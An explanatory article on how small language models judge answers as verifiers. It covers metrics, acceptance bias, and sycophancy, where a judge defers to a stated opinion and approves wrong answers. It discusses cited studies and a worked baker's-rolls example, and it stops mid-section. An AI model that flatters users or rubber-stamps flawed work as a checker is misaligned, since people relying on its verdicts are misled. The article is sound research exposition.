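# How small language models judge the answers they are shown

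## What it means for a small model to judge an answer

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, one piece at a time. Besides answering questions, it can check answers. Someone gives it a question and a proposed answer, usually with the working written out, and asks whether the answer is right. The model that wrote the answer is the *solver*, and the model that checks it is the *judge*, which many papers call a "verifier". When one model does both, the task is called *self-evaluation*.

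Small models, the kind that run on a laptop or a single graphics card, often judge answers badly. They accept answers that misread the question or contain arithmetic errors, and they tend to approve working that reads well. Some large models make these mistakes too, and some judges have the opposite fault of rejecting good work.

The simplest judgment a model can give is one word. *LUMOS* (2026) gives the model a multiple-choice question, some reasoning and a proposed answer, and has it choose between "correct" and "incorrect". There are four possible outcomes: the model accepts a right answer, accepts a wrong one, rejects a right one or rejects a wrong one.

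Other set-ups produce a number. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) ends the prompt where the model would write "True" or "False" about its own answer, and compares the weights the model gives to the two words. A language model gives every possible next word a weight. If T is the total weight on the various spellings of "True", and F the total on "False", the score is T / (T + F), so weights of 3 and 1 give 0.75. The score carries more information than the word, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "True" if the cut-off is one half. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) collects ratings from 1 to 5 as well as verdicts, because summaries and conversations have no single right answer.

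A judge can also write a critique. In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) prompt a model to copy out each step of a solution and write feedback under it, saying whether the step is correct and, if it isn't, why.

### How small is small, and why bother

A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Researchers don't agree on where to divide small models from large ones. Zhang and colleagues put the line at 13 billion parameters and remark that the distinction depends on context. Laddha and colleagues put it at 14 billion, as do Bi, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) in *JudgeBoard*. Kim, in *SIEVE*, tests "small" models of 2 to 31 billion, the largest of which would count as large in *JudgeBoard*. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) sets the limit at 7 billion.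 *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) uses a range of 1 to 12 billion, occasionally extended to 20 billion, and *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, includes anything under about 20 billion. Most of the models that researchers have tried as cheap judges have roughly 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but a finding about "small models" means little without their sizes.

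Most of these definitions depend on how much memory a model needs. Sood and Savelka (2026) explain in *Punching Above Their Weight* that each parameter takes two bytes in the usual 16-bit format, so a model with 3 billion parameters needs 6 to 7 gigabytes and one with 8 billion needs about 16. Many phones and laptops have 8 gigabytes. The cutoff for a small model keeps changing because hardware improves and storing parameters at 8 bits halves the memory needed.

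The most obvious advantage of using a small model as a judge is efficiency. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper arguing for small models, describes serving a 7-billion-parameter model as 10 to 30 times more efficient than serving a 70- to 175-billion-parameter one, counting delay, energy and computation. This matters more for judging than for most uses because a judge has to read every answer, including all ten if someone samples ten answers to each question.

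A small judge that runs locally also gives its users more control. Laddha and colleagues point out that when a judge sits behind a company's interface, the data leave the local network and the model can change without notice. A local judge avoids both problems. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), for instance, uses an 8-billion-parameter model on fixed local hardware to mark answers, so the same input gives almost exactly the same output.

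Agents are programs in which a language model carries out a series of actions, such as searching or running code. Checking each action could stop an error before later actions build on it, provided the check takes little compute. Kim observes that these systems increasingly rely on the model that wrote the answer to check it, instead of a person. A judge that approves too readily is worse than having no judge in such a system, because it marks errors as correct before later actions build on them.

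### The baker's rolls

A baker makes 48 rolls a day for 7 days and sells five sixths of them. How many rolls are left? The baker made 336 and sold 280, so 56 remain. Here is that solution beside two wrong ones.

| Solution | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48 × 7 = 336; 5/6 × 336 = 280; 336 − 280 = 56 | 56 |
| Misreading | 48 × 7 = 336; 5/6 × 336 = 280 | 280 |
| Slip | 48 × 7 = 336; 5/6 × 336 = 280; 336 − 280 = 66 | 66 |

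The misreading gives the number of rolls sold, when the question asks how many are left. A judge that checks only the arithmetic will find no error, because 48 times 7 is 336 and five sixths of 336 is 280. To catch the mistake, the judge has to compare what 280 stands for with the word "left" in the question. A rough estimate would also catch it, since 280 is most of the 336 rolls, and a baker who has sold five sixths of them can't have most of them left.

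To catch the slip, a judge can redo the subtraction, or add 280 and 66 and notice that the sum is 346, ten more rolls than the baker made. Rereading the question doesn't help, because the plan is sound and the error is in one line. A judge could also ignore the working and take one sixth of 336, which is 56. This catches both errors, but it requires the judge to solve the problem itself.

A superficial approval of 280 might read: "The solution finds the total number of rolls, takes five sixths of it, and arrives at 280. The steps are clear and the arithmetic is right. Correct." Everything in it is true except the verdict. An approval of 66 might add that the solution "then subtracts the rolls sold from the total, leaving 66", which repeats the faulty line without recomputing it. These approvals are recognizably superficial because much the same text would fit the correct solution, where it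 would give the right verdict. A judge's record on right answers alone therefore can't show whether it checked anything.

### Choices that change the task

"Judging an answer" covers tasks of quite different difficulty, and results from one often don't carry over to another.

The judge's task depends heavily on whether it is shown the correct answer. In *reference-based* judging, the prompt includes the correct answer. If that answer is 56, the judge can reject 280 by comparing the two numbers, without understanding the problem about bakers. Laddha and colleagues use this method, as does *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, whose 8-billion-parameter judge receives the question, the correct answer and the predicted answer and replies YES or NO. In *reference-free* judging, the model receives only the question and the answer it must judge. Bi and colleagues use this method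 and keep the correct answers only for marking the judges.

Reference-free judging is the harder task, and it is what a person needs when deciding whether to trust a new answer without already having the correct one. Reference-based judging suits benchmarks and training, where an answer key exists but correct answers can be worded in many ways. An intermediate approach is to give the model a correct solution as a hint. In preliminary experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that this made it easier for a model to criticise a wrong solution, because it could compare the two step by step.

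It also matters whether the judge wrote the answer. A model that misread "left" as "sold" while solving the problem may do so again while checking, and so accept 280. Another model might not make that mistake. Zhang and colleagues split self-correction, in which a model judges its own answer and rewrites it if it finds fault, into verifying and refining. They then used GPT-4, a much stronger outside judge, as the verifier to see how much of the difficulty came from verifying. The judges in *JudgeBoard* mark answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so those results are not direct evidence of how well models judge their own answers.

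Finally, a judge may look at the final answer alone or at every step. In Laddha and colleagues' quick setting, the judge gets ten tokens (word pieces) for its response and is told to look only at the final answer. Their slow setting allows up to 8,192 tokens of step-by-step text, a *chain of thought*, before the verdict. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* goes further than the quick setting by hiding the solver's reasoning from the judge, because it might bias the verdict.

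Judging the final answer and judging the steps give different verdicts when errors cancel. A solution that puts 48 × 7 at 326 and the rolls sold at 270 still ends on 56, so a judge of final answers should accept it and a judge of steps should reject it. Zhang and colleagues favour feedback on each step partly because it discourages bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. But step-by-step checking can also miss a wrong answer. Every line of the solution based on a misreading can pass, and the solution fails only when somebody asks whether 280 answers the question.

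### Inability, acceptance bias and sycophancy

Suppose a judge accepts 280. There are at least three explanations, and they call for different remedies.

The judge may be unable to find the error. Give it the bare question and it too produces 280, or something no better.

A small model may instead have an *acceptance bias*, a tendency to output "correct" whatever the answer's quality. Such a judge may well get the correct answer, 56, when it has to solve the problem itself, and still approve wrong answers such as 280, 66 or 12.

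Or the cause may be *sycophancy*, which means giving way to a belief or preference that someone has expressed, at the expense of correctness. A sycophantic judge rejects 280 under a neutral prompt but accepts it when the prompt adds "I'm fairly sure it's 280". *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) applies the word only when the user gives such a cue, explicit or implied, so politeness and warmth alone don't qualify. A change of verdict isn't always sycophancy either. *Pander Score* (2026) gives the example of a patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis, which isn't sycophancy because the diagnosis is new evidence. The same applies to a judge that withdraws its approval of 280 after seeing a correct solution.

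The literature often does not distinguish these. In *JudgeBoard*, the 3-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2 rejected only 3.2 percent of the wrong algebra answers. Its overall accuracy was about 52 percent on a set with roughly as many right answers as wrong ones, so it must have accepted nearly everything. Bi and colleagues treat such a pattern as a possible sign of sycophancy. But their prompt gives a question and an answer to check, and nobody in it states a view. If the answer itself counted as its writer's implicit claim, every mistaken approval would be sycophancy, and the word would no longer distinguish one kind of mistaken approval from another. An inability to tell right answers from wrong ones, together with a lean towards "correct", explains the low rejection rate just as well.

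In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models, mostly large commercial ones, judge feedback on school pupils' faulty Python programs. The models typically accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this imbalance "agreeableness", a more careful name for the pattern because they define it without assuming a cause. The pattern is clearly not limited to small models.

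Models can also lean towards "no". Survey researchers use the term acquiescence bias for people's tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested for it in five models with at least 8 billion parameters. Braun took questions about legal texts that offered a neutral choice between two options and reworded them as yes/no questions. In English, answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. "No" answers also rose in four of the five models when the question began "Do you disagree", where "no" means agreement. So these models favoured the word "no" rather than disagreement itself. The texts were all legal, and German and Polish showed no clear pattern, but the result is reason to be suspicious of any judge that has only been asked "Is this answer correct?" and never "Is this answer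 wrong?".

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses signal detection theory to separate two things that accuracy mixes. One is how well a judge tells flawed work from sound work, and the other is how much doubt it needs before it rejects. None of the five judges tested was small. One wrongly rejected 58 percent of correct recommendations, and 96 percent when a detailed account of the work was attached, while the group caught nearly every planted error throughout. The distinction also helps explain weak judges. A model that can't tell 56 from 280 still has to output one verdict or the other, and its inability alone doesn't determine which. To approve answers steadily, it must also favour "correct" by default.

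Sycophancy is easier to separate from ignorance. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) count only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. If the model then repeats a user's false claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5, they call it sycophantic agreement. If it repeats a true claim, they call it genuine agreement. They found that the two correspond to different patterns in the model's internal activity. Strengthening the sycophantic pattern made the model echo more false claims but left genuine agreement largely unchanged, in models of 4 and 8 billion parameters as well as a larger one. So the distinction seems to exist in the models and not only in the definitions. Their design doesn't separate deference to a person from a habit of agreeing with any claim the model is shown, since both would count as sycophantic agreement.

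Evidence about a small judge has to distinguish these cases before anyone can conclude why a wrong answer got through. For the baker's rolls, that means asking the judge the bare question to see whether it reaches 56, then collecting its verdicts on 56, 280 and 66, first with no opinion attached and then after somebody has stated a view. A single overall rate can't separate the cases. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) makes this point about sycophancy scores, noting that two models with the same score may fail for different reasons and need different fixes. An instruction to be stricter might help a judge that can work out 56 but approves 280 anyway, while a judge that can't work out 56 may only start rejecting 56 too.

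## How the quality of a verdict is measured

A judge's verdicts on a set of answers give four counts: correct answers accepted, correct answers rejected, wrong answers accepted, and wrong answers rejected. The usual measures are different ratios of these counts, and the same judge can look excellent on one measure and nearly useless on another.

- True acceptance rate (true positive rate) = right answers accepted ÷ all right answers
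- False acceptance rate (false positive rate) = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
- Error detection rate (true negative rate) = wrong answers rejected ÷ all wrong answers = 1 − false acceptance rate
- Balanced accuracy = (true acceptance rate + error detection rate) ÷ 2
- Verifier gain = (right answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted) − (right answers ÷ all answers)

Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the truth. It also averages the true acceptance rate and the error detection rate, but with unequal weights. If *a* is the share of answers that are right, then

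accuracy = *a* × true acceptance rate + (1 − *a*) × error detection rate

When 94 percent of the answers are right, a judge that goes from catching every error to catching none loses only 6 percentage points of overall accuracy. It could make up that loss by accepting somewhat more of the right answers.

### One judge and 500 answers

This happens in an experiment by Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, judge 500 of its own answers to GSM8K, a set of school word problems like the one about the baker. The judge saw either the final answer alone or the answer with its reasoning. Of the 500 answers, 470 were right. Showing the reasoning raised the judge's agreement with the truth from 75.2 to 94.6 percent, but the improvement looks less impressive on the other measures.

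| | Answer only | Answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 358 of 470 | 469 of 470 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Accuracy | (358 + 18) / 500 = 75.2% | (469 + 4) / 500 = 94.6% |
| True acceptance rate | 358 / 470 = 76.2% | 469 / 470 = 99.8% |
| False acceptance rate | 12 / 30 = 40.0% | 26 / 30 = 86.7% |
| Error detection rate | 18 / 30 = 60.0% | 4 / 30 = 13.3% |
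| Balanced accuracy | (76.2 + 60.0) / 2 = 68.1% | (99.8 + 13.3) / 2 = 56.6% |
| Verifier gain | 358 / 370 − 94.0% = 2.8 points | 469 / 495 − 94.0% = 0.7 points |

These counts are calculated from the paper's percentages. Its "overconfidence" column gives 2.4 percent without the reasoning and 5.2 percent with it. The paper defines overconfidence as the proportion of incorrect answers that the judge accepts as correct, but 2.4 percent of 30 wrong answers is less than one answer. The column must be a share of all 500 answers, because agreement, overconfidence and the column for rejected right answers then add up to 100 percent (75.2 + 2.4 + 22.4). So the judge accepted 12 wrong answers without the reasoning and 26 with it. The second figure is nearly nine in ten of the wrong answers, whereas the paper's definition would suggest about one in twenty.

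A judge that marked every answer correct would agree with the truth on 470 of the 500 answers. Qwen3-8B agreed with it on 473 when shown the reasoning, but on only 376 when not. Without the reasoning, the model still caught 18 of the 30 errors, but it also rejected 112 right answers. Tu and colleagues warn that such an easy dataset can create an illusion of improvement. On a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to harder problems, removing the reasoning lowered agreement from 67.9 to 57.9 percent.

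With only thirty wrong answers, each one moves the false acceptance rate by 3.3 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 25 to 58 percent without the reasoning and from about 70 to 95 percent with it, so the rate is fairly clearly higher with the reasoning, but the exact rates are uncertain.

### What balanced accuracy and verifier gain are for

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* for giving right and wrong answers equal weight. They also reject F1, a popular alternative to accuracy, because it leaves out the wrong answers that a judge correctly rejects. On the GSM8K counts, F1 has the same problem as accuracy and rises from 0.85 to 0.97.

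Their argument starts from a common use of judges, which is to estimate how often a model is right. If a solver is right on a share *a* of questions, the judge will accept

*a* × true acceptance rate + (1 − *a*) × false acceptance rate

of its answers. Now take a second solver that is right 10 points more often. The share of answers accepted goes up by 10 points times the difference between the two rates, a quantity called Youden's J, which equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. For Qwen3-8B, J is 0.36 without the reasoning and 0.13 with it. A true gap of 10 points would therefore show up as 3.6 points or as 1.3 points, and the smaller gap is much easier to lose in the noise. This assumes that the judge's two rates stay the same from one solver to the next, which they may not.

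Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Picking the judge with the highest balanced accuracy identified the best one for ranking models 75.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.5 percent for accuracy and 61.7 percent for F1. They drew the simulated judges' rates evenly from 0 to 1, so many were worse than chance, and the margins may differ for real judges.

Verifier gain answers a more practical question: is it worth putting this judge behind this solver? Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, derive it from a procedure called rejection sampling, in which the solver keeps writing answers until the judge accepts one. With unlimited attempts, they reason, the share of final answers that are right approaches the share of accepted answers that are right. Subtracting the solver's own accuracy gives the improvement. A little algebra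 turns their definition into

verifier gain = *a* × (1 − *a*) × (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate) ÷ share of answers accepted

The gain is zero when the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, however strict or lenient it is. It can't exceed 1 − *a*, which is 6 points for the GSM8K answers, because a filter can't remove more errors than there are.

To test the measure, Lu and colleagues ran the procedure with all 144 pairings of 12 solvers and 12 judges, allowing up to ten attempts per question. The predicted gains tracked the real ones, more closely at ten attempts than at three. The formula assumes that the solver sometimes gets each question right, because resampling can't help with a question it always gets wrong. It also doesn't count the right answers a judge rejects. A judge that accepted a single right answer and rejected the other 499 would still score the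 full 6-point gain, so the true acceptance rate should be reported with the gain.

### Separating poor discrimination from acceptance bias

Balanced accuracy also has a weakness, because a low score can come from either poor discrimination between right and wrong answers or a strong lean towards "correct". Chen and colleagues used signal detection theory to measure the two separately.

Imagine that each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is right. Right answers tend to give more than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves side by side. The judge accepts whatever lies above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which for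 a judge become

d′ = z(true acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ × [z(true acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1, and 98 percent about 2. A d′ of zero means the judge can't tell the groups apart. A negative c means the judge leans towards the verdict "correct".

Take three invented judges, each of which marks 100 right and 100 wrong answers.

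| Judge | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Lenient | 98 | 50 | 74% | 2.1 | −1.0 |
| Weak | 69 | 31 | 69% | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The lenient judge tells right answers from wrong ones as well as the even-handed judge does, but its threshold for accepting an answer is too low. With a higher threshold, it would accept about 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones. Raising the threshold would help the weak judge very little.

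When Qwen3-8B saw the reasoning behind the GSM8K answers, c went from about −0.2 to −2.0, a large shift towards acceptance, and d′ rose from about 1.0 to 1.7. So the drop in balanced accuracy doesn't show that the model became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The rise in d′ is also weak evidence that it became better, because it depends on the model having rejected exactly one right answer. If it had rejected five, d′ would have been 1.2, but the bias towards acceptance would still have been clear.

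Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found much the same thing with better data. They asked 14 models to judge candidate answers to questions about pictures, and added plausible explanations to the answers. On average, the criterion moved towards acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the kind of explanation, with no clear change in d′. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, even though the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points.

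The error detection rate can mislead when quoted alone. Without an explanation, the smallest judge tested, Qwen3-VL-2B, rejected 66.7 percent of the wrong answers, nearly twice as many as GPT-5.4, a large commercial model. But it also rejected 60.7 percent of the right ones. Its d′ is about 0.2, so it was close to rejecting at random.

These formulas assume the two bell curves are equally wide, and a single pair of rates isn't enough to test that. It may also be hard to move the criterion without changing sensitivity. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran 168,000 trials on three models to test whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, shifts only the criterion. Temperature changed sensitivity as well.

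### Changing one thing at a time

Two sets of verdicts can differ because the answers being judged differ. Paired designs avoid this by giving the judge the same item twice with one thing changed, so each answer serves as its own comparison.

The GSM8K experiment is paired, meaning the judge saw the same answers with and without the reasoning, and this partly makes up for the small number of wrong answers. Tu and colleagues report that on 3.0 percent of all items, or 15, the judge switched from rejecting a wrong answer to accepting it once it saw the reasoning. Acceptances of wrong answers rose by 14 overall, so one verdict must have switched the other way. If the reasoning made no difference and switches in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 1 would occur about once in 2,000 tries.

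But adding reasoning also adds text, and the extra text alone might change a verdict. Cai and colleagues controlled for this by attaching either generic filler that looked like an explanation or reasoning from a different question. The filler moved the criterion slightly towards rejection, and the reasoning from a different question moved it strongly in the same direction. The lean towards acceptance therefore seems to need text that supports the particular answer.

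*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) keeps the error the same and changes its apparent author. It compares how often models correct an error in their own output with how often they correct it when it comes from outside, for instance from a user. The errors have to be planted, because if researchers collected only mistakes that a model had made and left uncorrected, its correction rate on its own output would necessarily be zero. However, planted errors may not resemble the ones a model would make itself. Text in the model's output also appears at a different place in the conversation from text in a user's message, so a difference in correction rates could come from position as well as authorship.

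For sycophancy, the pairing sets a neutral prompt against one that states an opinion. The usual practice is to count the whole fall in accuracy as sycophancy. On the forum LessWrong, andrejfsantos (2025), in *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy*, showed why this is too quick. He or she gave Mistral 7B multiple-choice science questions, and its accuracy fell from 75 to 40.7 percent when the prompt began "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong option. That is a drop of 34 points. The post then tries to find out how much of it has nothing to do with anybody's opinion:

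- With the opening words kept but no option named, accuracy was 74.2 percent. The extra words alone cost about 1 point.
- With a wrong option named in an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a shop called "Answer A", accuracy was 56.3 percent.
- With the option's name in that irrelevant sentence replaced by a neutral word, accuracy was 68.3 percent. Repeating an option's name therefore cost 12 points by itself.

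Subtracting the 1 point and the 12 points leaves about 22 points of sycophancy, less than two thirds of the original figure. This was a course project with one model and one kind of question, so the 22 shouldn't be applied to other models. The subtraction also assumes that the effects add up, which nobody has shown. The objection is still a good one, and it applies directly to judges. "I'm fairly sure it's 280" expresses a view, but it also adds another mention of 280 to the prompt. A fair control would mention 280 for an unrelated reason, perhaps as the bakery's street number.

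### Scores instead of verdicts

When a judge gives a score, researchers can examine its discrimination without choosing a threshold. The best-known score of this kind, P(True), comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an Anthropic study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). It works much like the T / (T + F) score from the first section. Kadavath and colleagues used it to have models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters judge their own answers.

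AUROC measures how well such scores rank answers, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration, which AUROC does not measure, is how closely the scores match the share of answers that are right. For example, about 80 percent of the answers that score 0.8 should be right. The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between each score and the truth, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and a model that always gives 0.5 gets 0.25.

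A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose it gives 0.95 to the correct answer, 56 rolls, and 0.90 and 0.85 to the wrong answers, 280 and 66. It has ranked them perfectly, so its AUROC is 1. But its Brier score is 0.51, about twice as bad as always giving 0.5, and with a cut-off of 0.5 it accepts all three answers. A cut-off of 0.92 would accept only the correct one. Finding that cut-off requires answers whose correctness is already known, and Collot and colleagues advise keeping these separate from the answers used to grade the judge.

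Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) separated right from wrong answers, and did so better in larger models. Without worked examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and typically near 50 percent. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved this separation. The Brier score could be misleading on some tasks because the smaller models got almost every problem wrong, so they could score well by giving every answer a value near zero.

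Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size judge answers written by models of the other sizes. Answers from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whatever the size of the judge. A judge tested on a weak solver's answers will therefore look better in a benchmark than it would on a strong solver's. The result also gives reason to doubt that a judge's acceptance rates stay fixed when the solver changes. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's difficulty in judging its own answers may arise because those answers lie close to the line between what it takes to be valid and what it doesn't.

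That work dates from 2022, and most of the models had not been trained as chat assistants. P(True) suits a judge that gives its verdict immediately, but many judges now write out their reasoning first. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined the probabilities of the verdict words in such judges and found them uninformative. The reasoning has already settled the verdict by the time the model states it.

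### Where the counts themselves go wrong

All of these measures require knowing which answers are right. Lu and colleagues check final answers by exact matching with the reference where there is one correct answer, and by the rules of the puzzle where there are several, as in Sudoku. Exact matching can reject a right answer written in an unexpected form. Tu and colleagues instead have a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compare each answer with the reference, but that model can also make mistakes. Even a 1 percent error rate in 500 labels means five mislabelled answers. If all five were right answers labelled wrong, they would make up a sixth of the 30 answers labelled wrong, and the judge would be marked as mistaken for accepting them.

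Cleaning up the labels can also skew a test. Cai and colleagues removed questions that GPT-5.4 failed or flagged as faulty. This probably removed many bad labels, but it also removed questions that are hard for a strong model, where a judge's help would be most useful.

Judges sometimes give no usable verdict. Lu and colleagues discard outputs that lack a final verdict in the required box. Laddha and colleagues record a third outcome, "Undefined", and note that models which always reason first can use up the ten-token allowance before reaching a verdict. How researchers count these cases can change the result a great deal. Suppose a judge faces 100 wrong answers, rejects 30, accepts 30 and reaches the token limit before giving a verdict on the other 40. Its error detection rate is 50 percent if the researcher drops the unfinished cases, and 30 percent if the researcher counts them as missed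 errors. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges that compare two responses, reports the share of usable verdicts separately from the share in the correct format, so that a usable verdict in the wrong format isn't counted as missing.

Software can also misread a clear verdict. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a first run that produced 190 verdicts of "CORRECT", none of "INCORRECT", and a score of 100 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on trivia questions. The program had searched each verdict for the word "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT". The bug could have been mistaken for an extreme acceptance bias, but the researchers caught it because they had read some of the transcripts and knew the model had got questions wrong. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends forcing judges to put the verdict in a fixed field, which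 makes misreadings much less likely.

The wording of the prompt matters as well. Tu and colleagues told their judge to reply with only "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if it wasn't. They counted "uncertain" as a rejection, although it might only mean that the model couldn't work out the problem right away. The judge could simply have been unsure about some of the 112 correct answers it "rejected" when it wasn't shown the reasoning. When it was shown the reasoning, the prompt also had an extra sentence explaining where the reasoning was, and no control condition tested the effect of that sentence alone.

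Even changes that should not matter can affect the verdict. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), reordering alone changed whether the verdict was correct on 8 percent of 300 claims. Changes from wrong to right partly offset changes from right to wrong in the total, but reordering alone could easily produce a gap of two or three points between judges on a few hundred answers.

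## How a model's own solving ability limits its checking

A judge that writes out its reasoning often begins by solving the problem itself, then bases its verdict on whether its answer matches the solver's. For the baker's rolls, a judge that gets 56 will catch both errors, but one that gets 280 will accept that answer and reject the right one. A judge that can't solve the problem has no answer to compare, and can only go by how plausible the solver's working looks.

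*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much verdicts depend on solving ability. The researchers used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model wrote 64 answers to each of 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The researchers kept eight of each set of 64 for judging, four right and four wrong where possible. Each model then judged answers from all 15 models, writing an explanation before each verdict, without seeing the reference answer. A problem counted as hard if few of the models' answers to it were right.

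### Why judges reject right answers to hard problems

The true acceptance rate rose steadily as problems got easier in all three subject areas, but the error detection rate showed no consistent trend. Difficulty therefore mostly affected whether judges recognised right answers.

One of the hard problems involves two bags, each holding one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, and two of them have the colour that Alice moved, so the answer is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, got this right, but GPT-4o rejected its answer. GPT-4o argued that only one of the six balls would make the contents match, which implies a probability of 1/6, yet it gave 1/5 as its answer.

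To find out how common this is, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's explanations. On hard problems, 39.1 percent of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own solution. This doesn't prove that the mistakes caused the rejections, because a judge that rejects a right answer for some other reason may also write something false to justify it. The researchers didn't run the count for small judges, but their share could well be higher because they make more mistakes when solving.

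Some simple algebra shows what to expect from a judge that relies entirely on comparing answers. Let *s* be the share of problems it solves correctly. Let *m* be the chance that, when the judge gets a problem wrong, its answer is the same as the solver's wrong answer. If the judge's success doesn't depend on whose answer it is checking, then

true acceptance rate = *s*

error detection rate = 1 − (1 − *s*) × *m*

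balanced accuracy = ½ × [1 + *s* − (1 − *s*) × *m*]

On open-ended mathematics, two wrong answers often differ, so *m* is usually small. A judge that can't solve anything then rejects nearly everything and has a balanced accuracy of about 50 percent. Balanced accuracy can be lower on multiple-choice questions. With three options, a judge that always picks a wrong one rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25 percent. Zhou and colleagues use this argument to explain why their judges did worse than chance on hard reasoning questions, some of which have only three possible answers.

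In one such question, the premise is that platypuses are mammals, and the task is to decide whether it follows that they are reptiles. The answer key has "uncertain" because no premise rules out an animal being both. Qwen2.5-72B accepted most of the reasoning for "uncertain" but rejected that answer because its own was "no". Many people would also answer "no", so some of these wrongful rejections may be disagreements with the answer key.

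### Why a strong solver's mistakes are harder to catch

The solver's ability mainly affected how well judges detected errors. To compare solvers fairly, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every solver got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B, a much better solver. As solvers improved, nearly all the judges rejected a smaller share of wrong answers and accepted correct answers only slightly more often.

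The paper illustrates this with two wrong solutions to one problem, both checked by Qwen2.5-72B. Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. Both pick 2 with probability 1/36, and both pick odd primes with probability 25/36, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but also added the case where the sum is odd, which gave a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and calculated 13/18. GPT-4o omitted the case where both pick 2 and answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the claim that both numbers must be odd and accepted that answer.

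So a judge that can solve a problem may still not use that ability when the working is coherent. Two verdicts are too few to show how often this happens, but the researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini check a large sample of wrong answers for obvious faults (contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers). It found fewer of these in the wrong answers of stronger solvers.

Errors in the answer key might account for some of the decline, because they make some of a strong solver's right answers count as wrong. Zhou and colleagues rechecked answers that might have failed only because of their format, but this wouldn't catch errors in the key. Still, other studies found similar results. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that smaller models' answers were easier to classify as right or wrong. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the benefit of filtering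 answers through a judge grew with the judge's training compute and shrank with the solver's.

Filtering answers with a judge model helps middling solvers most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma2-27B, but the gap fell to 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. Weak solvers make many errors that a judge can detect, while the strongest make fewer errors, which are harder to detect.

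### Better solvers are usually better judges

Across all problems, models that solved more also judged better, and the relationship was nearly linear. The relationship looked quite different when Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty.

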